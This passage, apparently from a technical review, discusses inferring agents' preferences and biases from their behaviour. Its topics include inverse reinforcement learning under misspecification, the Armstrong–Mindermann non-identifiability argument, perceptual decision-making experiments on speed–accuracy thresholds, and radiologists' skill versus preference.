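Some departures are harmless. Fixing the inverse temperature at the wrong value rescales the weights but keeps their ratios correct. Suppose instead that the doctor accidentally gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases, no matter how clear the case is. Softmax describes this badly because it makes slips rare in clear cases, but her answers still switch at the same belief. If her patients' probabilities are spread evenly around that belief, the slips on the two sides cancel out, and the analyst will find the right break-even point and therefore the right weight ratio. Errors from a mistaken prior don't cancel out, because the prior pushes every estimate in the same direction.

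In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate derive conditions under which the inferred reward stays within a chosen margin of error. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. The doctor who waits until 95% is a small example of this.

An analyst can also be wrong about which options the agent had. If the scanner is out of service at weekends and the record does not mention it, the doctor will seem to decline a useful scan every Saturday, and the analyst will conclude that she dislikes paying for scans. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that this kind of mistake can be catastrophic. They also cite a more hopeful study by Chan and colleagues (2021), who simulated many biases from the psychological literature. Wrong models again led to large errors in the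 inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The findings are compatible because a theorem about what can happen covers the worst case, while Chan and colleagues tested particular biases.

### The case against inferring real preferences from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot infer both an agent's preferences and how her planning falls short of optimal from her behaviour without further assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. They assume the analyst knows what the agent would do in every situation, which no real analyst does.

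Their first premise is that any reward function fits any behaviour. Whatever the doctor does, and whatever we suppose she wants, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof is a single line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always output her actual behaviour. Watching her in more hospitals does not help, as the planner can cover those as well. The practical consequence is serious for anyone who wants to act on her behalf. By a result of Everitt and colleagues, whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward function that the data allow would make the helper's regret at least half as large as the worst possible. (Regret is the shortfall from the best policy.)

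Scientists usually deal with such an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. The second premise is that some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. They give three:

- The doctor wants nothing, and her planner outputs her behaviour regardless.
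- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- At every moment she hates exactly what she does, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations is only a few lines longer than the shortest program that produces her behaviour. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than that program, because running its planner on its reward function also produces her behaviour.

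The third premise comes from reversing both the doctor's preferences and her planning. In the sensible explanation, she wants to catch infections and plans fairly well. In the reversed explanation, she wants to miss them but plans badly in a way that leads to the same decisions. The program for the reversed explanation has only two extra minus signs.

The last premise is that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. If all four hold, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations over the sensible one.

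Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three premises, given a programming language in which operations such as "negate" and "take the maximum" are short. They need a condition like this because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not single out the sensible explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not either, since an absurd explanation can have its complexity split between them.

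The fourth premise is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are mostly qualitative. A sensible account of someone's biases has to include how strong they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to include that difference. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An account of the doctor's biases would therefore contain information about whoever wrote it, in addition to the information in her behaviour. Finally, philosophers and scientists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

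The disagreement between judges may matter less than Armstrong and Mindermann suppose. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If a judge has to make ten yes-or-no choices, each adding one bit, there are 1,024 sensible explanations, and their combined probability equals that of a single explanation ten bits shorter. If the doctor's preferences are the same in most of them, the analyst hardly needs to choose between them. This does not help with reversal, however, because each of the 1,024 has a reversed version of about the same length. The third premise alone is therefore enough to prevent us from using simplicity to determine whether the doctor is for or against infections.

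### What the analyst can add

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which goals are likely. The two authors hope that a small set of them will be enough for the task.

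The methods in the earlier sections already make some assumptions of this kind. Softmax requires the inverse temperature to be positive, which excludes the reversed doctor, who tries to make mistakes and fails. An inverse temperature of −10 with weights of −0.25 and −0.75 would give the same products in the formula as 10 with 0.25 and 0.75. Nobody checks against data that the inverse temperature is positive. Jarrett and colleagues accept that some such assumption is needed, but argue that it need not be that the agent is perfectly optimal.

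Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to get the assumptions from evolution by treating biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environments where they evolved. This approach would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly not the case.

Another reply is to look for evidence beyond behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls. She holds a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect him to win because he seems confident. Both explanations fit the call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which estimate she used and whether she called when her estimated chance of winning was above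 or below one half.

This works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and a brain has no such labels. Watching Alice play when she can see Bob's cards would also help, but the inference would then depend on the usual assumption that she plays sensibly when she knows the cards. Asking her also requires an assumption, because her answer is another piece of behaviour, and an analyst who takes it as sincere is assuming that her words reflect her wishes.

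### False beliefs and temptation

In practice, researchers choose a particular limitation, build it into the forward model and estimate its size. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* does this for false beliefs and for temptation. The agent walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. From her route, the method infers how much she values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees giving in to temptation, and how noisy her choices are. It assumes softmax choice, Bayesian updating and discounting in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its value, where k is her discount rate.

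With k = 1 and delays measured in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which she values at only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, valuing them at $3.44 and $3.23. When day 30 arrives, she prefers the $100 instead.

The same thing happens on the way to lunch. Say a donut is worth 6 and a meal at the vegetarian cafe is worth 10. The donut shop is three steps away, and the cafe is two steps beyond it. At the start, the cafe counts for 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 and the donut for 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for 6 and the cafe for 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33, so she goes in. A sophisticated agent foresees this switch and takes a longer route that avoids the shop, but a naive agent does not foresee it.

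In one test, an agent chose donuts twice and took the long route to the cafe once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and a higher one if the analyst assumes that very noisy choices are unlikely. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% said she prefers the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points.

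That is weak support, since the margin includes an even split. The other experiments are more convincing about how people explain behaviour. When 120 participants knew that the agent was well informed and had seen her go to the cafe before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route. Without that background, other participants more often suggested that she did not know a nearer shop was open, or that she liked one shop better. The model ranked the same three explanations highest. But the agents were fictional, so agreement with human judges cannot show that the method finds anyone's real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

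The method also treats the agent's undiscounted values, which rank the cafe above the donut shop, as her real preferences. Someone standing at the door of the donut shop might disagree with that ranking, and her route does not show which preferences are the real ones. Choosing the undiscounted values is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, although most people would probably accept it.

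### Fixing the preferences and estimating the bias

Jarrett and colleagues propose inverse bounded rational control for an analyst who fixes the agent's preferences in advance. Three parameters describe how the agent falls short of those preferences. Flexibility is how readily she departs from a default way of acting to get a better result. Optimism is how far her view of the world is biased towards what would suit her. In diagnosis, it makes her treat tests as more informative than they are. Adaptivity is how willing she is to make large changes to her beliefs. An agent with low adaptivity is averse to surprises, and in the simulation she settles for less evidence.

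In that simulation, a test is right 70% of the time, half the patients are ill, each test costs 1, a correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 36. An unbiased doctor tends to diagnose the disease after three positive results, when she is 93% sure. Two biased doctors tend to diagnose it after two, when the correct probability of disease is 84%. One is optimistic about the test's accuracy. If she thought it was right 80% of the time, for instance, she would be 94% sure after two positives. The other reads the evidence correctly but has low adaptivity and a lower threshold.

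Jarrett and colleagues first applied ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes full rationality, to these doctors. A wrong diagnosis was actually 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good, but the method estimated ratios of 2.70 ± 0.31 for the optimistic doctor and 2.60 ± 0.29 for the other. The estimates make both doctors seem to care less about errors than they do, and don't show that the doctors have different biases. Inverse bounded rational control identified each doctor's bias from 1,000 episodes per doctor.

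It could do so because the analyst had fixed the preferences at their true values. An unbiased doctor for whom an error was only 2.6 times as bad would presumably also stop after two positives, but with 3.6 fixed in advance, the method would have to describe her as biased. This is acceptable for a hospital that wants to know how far its doctors depart from its policy. An analyst can't use the method to learn what the doctors value, because their preferences have to be specified first.

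The application to real records has the same limit. Using data on 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's study described earlier, Jarrett and colleagues set the cost of an MRI scan at 1 and the value of reaching 90% certainty at 2.5. They estimated the optimism parameter β, for which small positive values mean strong optimism and very large ones mean none. It was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They interpret this as less optimism towards groups at higher risk, in line with medical knowledge. The gap between 3.86 and the other values could be meaningful, but the differences among the three groups probably aren't, because the strength of the bias depends on 1 ÷ β, which is below 0.002 for all three. And if doctors value scans more for older patients, using one fixed value for everyone may make that difference look like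 a change in optimism.

### Estimating how far ahead an agent plans

Under softmax, an option's probability depends on how good it is and not on how hard it was to find, which is a weakness when the agent is short-sighted. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) replaces softmax's noise with a limit on computation. It assumes that the agent runs a known planning procedure, such as a search through possible moves, and stops after a certain number of steps, called her budget. The analyst infers the agent's goals together with a probability distribution over budgets, since the agent may think harder on some occasions than on others.

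The analyst has to work out what the agent would do under every possible computation budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid most of this work by using procedures that improve their answer step by step. A search 20 steps deep also produces the result of every shallower search, so one run covers all 20 budgets.

The first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits of different value. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly, and it predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, against 20% for a softmax model and 16% for a model that assumed 20 steps for everyone. The softmax model estimated about the same noise for all the agents, so it did not capture how far each one looked ahead, which was the only difference between them. These were ideal conditions, because the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed.

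The other 56% of moves matter to an analyst interested in preferences. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the errors came entirely from wrong estimates of what the exits were worth. Some of the errors must be due to chance, because the agents chose their moves with some randomness. But if the suggestion is even partly right, the method estimated the agents' planning depth more accurately than their preferences.

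With people, the gain in prediction was small or absent. In one dataset, a speaker described a colour so that a listener could pick it out from three. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the players by skill, their model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for softmax. With grouping by difficulty, it did worse than softmax, at 82.7% against 83.5%. On chess moves, it scored about 44.2%, roughly half a percentage point above a model that adjusted a different part of the search.

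The budgets were more informative. They were larger for stronger chess players, and for players facing stronger opponents or playing under longer time limits. The weakest players of the colour game seemed to use words literally, while better ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. This is good evidence that the budget measures something real about planning, but little evidence about preferences, because the researchers already knew that the players wanted to win the game or be understood.

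For the greedy doctor, the budget would be the number of tests she looks ahead. An analyst could not tell from her first records whether she had a budget of one and a test cost of 0.03 or unlimited foresight and a test cost of 0.05. After the price doubled, the far-sighted doctor would stop testing patients who start at 20%, while the short-sighted one would keep testing them.

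## Costs and thresholds estimated from people and animals

Hospital records rarely show how hard each case was or how good the doctor's evidence was. Experimenters can control both, so much of the work on real agents uses a simple laboratory task. A cloud of dots appears on a screen. Some drift together to the left or right while the rest jump at random, and the observer has to report the direction of the drift. The share of dots that move together is the motion strength. The direction is obvious at 50%, and there is no shared direction to detect at 0%. The observer can look for as long as she likes, so every trial gives both an answer and a response time.

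### A cost that rises during a decision

In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) used this task to estimate what it costs an observer to keep looking. They analysed 2,615 trials from one monkey, 3,534 from another, and about 560 from each of six people.

Their forward model is a drift-diffusion model in which the observer does not know how strong the motion is on a given trial. She pays a cost for each second of looking, and this cost may change in any way as the trial goes on. She chooses her thresholds to maximise

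reward rate = (average reward − average cost of looking) ÷ average time from one trial to the next

Dynamic programming finds the best thresholds for any given cost. Looking longer delays later trials, so the calculation also subtracts the observer's reward rate for each second that passes.

To work backwards from the decisions, the researchers needed to know how sure the observer was when she answered. They couldn't record a monkey's belief, but in this model accuracy matches the belief held when the observer stops to answer. If 80% of the answers given after 0.6 seconds are right, the threshold at 0.6 seconds must be 80%.

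At the threshold, answering now and continuing to look are equally good, and this equality determines the cost of looking. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and another tenth of a second of looking would raise an observer's chance of being right from 80% to 82%. The extra look would raise her expected reward by 0.02. If her reward rate is 0.1 per second, delaying later trials by a tenth of a second loses her 0.01. The remaining 0.01 must be the cost of looking for that tenth of a second, which comes to 0.1 per second. The calculation starts at the latest decision time in the record, on the assumption that she would certainly stop then, and works back to the start of the trial.

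The estimated cost changed over time. For the monkeys, it stayed roughly level and then climbed steeply, after about 0.4 seconds for one and 0.65 seconds for the other. The average curve for the six people was level for up to 0.2 seconds, dipped slightly, and then rose almost in a straight line. It rose two to five times less than the monkeys' curves over the same span. The researchers shifted each person's curve to start at zero before averaging, so the average shows how the cost changed but not how large it was. In a recovery test with 6,000 simulated trials, the method found the true cost whether it was constant, rising steadily or accelerating, except in the first tenth of a second.

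This inference works only if the observer weighs early and late evidence equally, knows how often each motion strength occurs, and sets the best thresholds for her own costs. The analyst must also assume how much a wrong answer matters to her. Drugowitsch and colleagues tried penalties of zero, one and two times the reward, and the estimated cost rose in each case.

The assumption that thresholds are optimal is the most important one, because any threshold is optimal for some cost that varies with time. A monkey with a fixed habit of settling for weaker evidence after half a second would produce the same rising cost curve. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for optimal thresholds is indirect. The observers' accuracy fell with time, as it would under optimal thresholds when difficulty varies, but many suboptimal thresholds would have the same effect.

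The monkeys' early answers are separate evidence that looking had a cost. The experimenters never gave a reward before a minimum time, effectively about 0.65 seconds for one monkey and 1.1 seconds for the other, so each monkey could have kept looking until then and improved its accuracy without delaying the reward. Yet the first answered early on 51% of trials and the second on 92%. Unless the monkeys had failed to learn the schedule, looking must have been unpleasant or tiring. The estimated cost also began to climb near the minimum time, which differed between the monkeys. The researchers therefore doubt that the body's energy use can fully explain the cost, and suggest that it may reflect how an animal divides its attention.

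The human estimates are harder to interpret. Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) point out in *Of monkeys and men* that the six people received the same pay however well they did. Their "reward" must be some private satisfaction in being right, and the analyst has no independent measure of it.

### Thresholds read from response times

In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) instructed four people to earn as many points per minute as possible. Each person completed 40 sessions of 13 minutes, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. A bar on the screen showed how they were doing.

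After ten sessions, the researchers added a deadline to half the trials without telling the participants. If a participant had not answered by the deadline, the trial ended as though she had blinked or looked away. The researchers set the deadlines so that about 10% of trials would be lost if participants did not change their behaviour. Twenty sessions later, they removed the deadlines for the last ten sessions, again without notice.

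Analysts often assume that the boundary is flat or follows some simple curve, and then fit the curve. Kira and colleagues avoid this. In a drift-diffusion model with a known quality of evidence, the boundary determines how often decisions end at each moment, so the analyst can work back from the decision times to the boundary. Their method first subtracts from each response time an estimate of the time needed to see the dots and move the eyes. It then goes through the trial in steps of half a millisecond, doing two things at each step:

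1. For each motion strength, it calculates how much evidence could have built up by now in the trials that are still undecided.
2. It places the two bounds at equal distances from zero, so that the share of trials beyond them matches the share of decisions the participant made at that moment.

For example, if 1% of all trials ended at a given instant, the method places the bounds where they cut off 1% of the possible paths. This leaves only three numbers to fit: the quality of the evidence, and the average and spread of the time spent on seeing and moving. In simulations, the method recovered flat, falling and wavy bounds.

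The participants' boundaries fell during each trial. Once the deadlines began, all four people lowered their boundaries, which also fell more steeply. They answered 34% sooner on average at zero motion strength and 9% sooner at the highest strength. Accuracy dropped only slightly, because the change mostly cut short slow decisions that had been close to guesses. Three of the four sped up within the first session, after losing only 9 to 12 trials. When the deadlines stopped, three people slowed again, though not quite to their original speed.

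The researchers then used dynamic programming to find the boundary that would have earned each person the most points per minute. Participants earned about 99% of this maximum before and after the deadlines began. Three of the four would have earned less if they had kept their old boundaries.

A threshold some way from the best one does only slightly worse, as with the doctor who waited until she was 95% sure, so the 99% does not prove that these people cared only about points. Suppose an observer gains or loses one point per answer, has 3 seconds between decisions, and receives evidence of constant quality at an information rate of 2 per second. Her best threshold is about 93%, but any threshold from 91% to 96% earns at least 99% as much. The thresholds at the two ends of that range imply error penalties that differ by a factor of two under the formula for an optimal agent.

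The shape of the boundary makes little difference to earnings either. Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019), in *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*, find that constant and changing thresholds earn similar rewards in most settings. This may be why all four participants did well even though their boundaries had noticeably different shapes and the optimal boundaries were much alike. The participants also moved their boundaries in the right direction when the conditions changed, which is stronger evidence that they were pursuing points.

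### Why many people wait too long

In shorter experiments, people often take more time than would earn them the most. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* (2009), using a prediction that doesn't require estimating anyone's threshold. The prediction uses the total of the delay between trials, any extra delay after errors, and the time needed to see and respond. For an observer who maximises rewards per second, each error rate corresponds to one decision time as a fraction of that total. If she is wrong 10% of the time and the total is 2 seconds, she should spend 0.34 seconds deciding. On average, their participants were slower and more accurate than they should have been.

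The 30–50% of participants who earned the most did fit the predictions, but this is partly to be expected, because people who come close to maximising their earnings tend to be among the top earners.

One explanation is that people value accuracy for its own sake. An analyst can allow for this by subtracting a private penalty q for each error:

adjusted reward rate = (share right − q × share wrong) ÷ average time per trial

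With q at 0.5, the observer who is wrong 10% of the time should spend 0.61 seconds deciding instead of 0.34. Bohil and Maddox also report, in *On the generality of optimal versus objective classifier feedback effects*, that observers sorting objects into categories put too much weight on accuracy even when told to maximise reward. But a model with q will fit slow responses well whatever their cause, because it has an extra number to adjust.

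People may also be cautious because they misjudge time. The best threshold depends on the delay between trials, which nobody can time exactly. An observer who is unsure of the delay should err towards a high threshold, because one that is too low reduces her earnings more than one that is too high. In the example with a best threshold of 93%, stopping at 84% loses about 9% of her earnings, while stopping at 97.5% loses about 4%, even though the two thresholds are equally far from the best one in log-odds. Her caution would then be a sensible response to uncertainty, and an analyst who ignored that uncertainty would mistake the caution for a fear of errors.

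People may also just need more practice. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010) trained 17 adults in 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions, paying 2 cents for every right answer and charging nothing for errors. Each session had five-minute blocks at five motion strengths from 0% to 32%. They also measured how precisely each person could reproduce intervals of 1 to 8 seconds, to compare errors in timing with errors in the choice of threshold.

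Early on, the participants behaved as if they put a large extra value on accuracy, but this bias shrank greatly with practice. By the end, their performance was close to the best possible when the motion was clear, and uncertainty about time could explain the remaining gap. They also used a single threshold for all motion strengths instead of the best one for each, although this reduced their performance very little. An analyst with only the first session's data would have inferred a strong preference for accuracy, which would have been wrong for the same people two weeks later.

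People don't always learn the best threshold with practice. In *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, participants watched a canoe move left and right and guessed which way it would end up. The canoe's position when a person answered showed directly how much evidence she required, which is her threshold. A cue announced whether each trial would be easy or hard, and hard trials called for a much lower threshold. Several participants never learned this in 40 one-minute blocks.

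### When the task decides who looks too cautious

Whether a threshold is too high also depends on the delays between trials. Suppose an observer earns a point for each right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. She receives information at a rate of 2 per second and needs 0.3 seconds to see and respond. With 0.4 seconds between trials, she would earn the most by answering when 64% sure. If the wait were 0.8 seconds after a right answer and 2.6 seconds after a wrong one, she would earn the most by answering when 84% sure. Someone who always answered when 80% sure would look far too cautious in the first task and slightly hasty in the second.

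Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, used the second set of delays because most earlier studies had used short ones. They asked 80 students to earn as many points per minute as they could, and analysed the data from 79. The students started out too cautious, but in the second half of the experiment their average threshold was close to the optimum. Individual students still differed widely. A model with a threshold above the optimum fitted 24 students best, one with a threshold below it fitted another 24 best, and one with the optimal threshold fitted 21 best. The other 10 fitted none of these descriptions.

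Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, looked at whether the task fixes the length of each block or its number of trials. In some experiments each block lasts a fixed time, so a faster participant gets more trials. In others the number of trials is fixed, so a participant who wants the highest total score should take as long as she needs. If people were slow because they wanted a high total, they should be closer to the best reward rate when the time is fixed.

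In the first two experiments, people with a fixed number of trials came at least as close to the best threshold as people with a fixed time. In the third, people with a fixed time did somewhat better, but they had also received instructions to maximise their reward rate and ignore their errors. Every group in all three experiments was too cautious but moved closer to the best threshold over the blocks.

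| Experiment | People analysed | Delay after a right answer | Delay after a wrong answer | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balci and colleagues | 17 | 1 s on average | 1 s on average | Near the best for clear motion, after long practice |
| Evans and colleagues | 79 | 0.8 s | 2.6 s | Near the best in the second half |
| Taylor and colleagues, first two experiments | 283 | 1 s | 2 s | Too high |
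| Taylor and colleagues, third experiment | 58 | 1 s | 1 s | Too high, by a larger margin |

The delays cannot account for all of these differences, because Taylor and colleagues also used a motion strength of 10%, half that of the 2018 experiment, and weaker evidence lowers the best threshold too. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that everybody has a strong taste for accuracy. Such a taste should have made nearly all of the 79 students too cautious, but about as many were too hasty. A habitual level of caution that people adjust slowly and incompletely fits the results better.

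A falling threshold could reflect learning, but also, as Taylor and colleagues point out, tiredness or boredom. They reject the idea that participants simply want to finish, because that would make people too fast. In an earlier study by two of the same researchers, people who received specific advice on how to adjust their speed came close to the best threshold but remained slightly too cautious. Not knowing the best strategy therefore seems to explain some of the excess caution, but probably not all of it.

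### Radiologists: skill or preference

Outside the laboratory, the analyst usually can't control the quality of the evidence, and a difference in skill can look like a difference in preference. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studies this problem in radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Some radiologists diagnose it much more often than others. The standard interpretation is that they see the same things but have different thresholds, perhaps because some are more afraid of missing a case.

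The study relies on patients having been assigned to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist's patients should include about the same share with pneumonia. The researchers can also estimate how many cases each radiologist missed, from patients who left without a diagnosis and turned out to have pneumonia soon afterwards. They can't observe false alarms directly but can calculate them by subtraction. Suppose 10% of a radiologist's patients have pneumonia, and she diagnoses it in 21% of her patients and misses it in 2%. She has caught 8%, so the other 13% are false alarms.

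Chan, Gentzkow and Yu find that radiologists who diagnose more patients also tend to miss more cases. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those with lower thresholds would diagnose more patients and miss fewer cases, so the radiologists must differ in skill.

In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends partly on skill. Suppose two radiologists both mind a missed case eight times as much as a false alarm, and 10% of their patients have pneumonia. The first has a sensitivity, d′, of 2 and the second has a d′ of 1. If each uses the best threshold for their skill, the first diagnoses pneumonia in 21% of patients and misses it in 1.7%, while the second diagnoses it in 31% and misses it in 3.5%. The second makes more diagnoses because she is less able to rule pneumonia out and would rather raise a false alarm than miss a case. An analyst who assumed that both had a d′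 of 2 would conclude that she minds a missed case about 16 times as much as a false alarm, twice the true figure.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu fit a model in which radiologists may differ in both skill and preference. They estimate that radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, and that less skilled radiologists respond by setting lower thresholds. Variation in skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnoses. A radiologist's threshold depends on both skill and preference, and their effects do not simply add up, so the remaining 61% cannot be attributed to preference. The 39% estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how radiologists read an image, but the finding that skill differs requires little more than comparing diagnoses with missed cases.

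The distinction matters for a hospital that wants its radiologists to be more consistent. A common guideline would be a natural remedy if they differed only in preference. But if the hospital made the second radiologist in the example diagnose only 21% of her patients, like the first, her missed cases would rise from 3.5% to 4.7% of patients. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu find that policies that improve skill do better than uniform guidelines.
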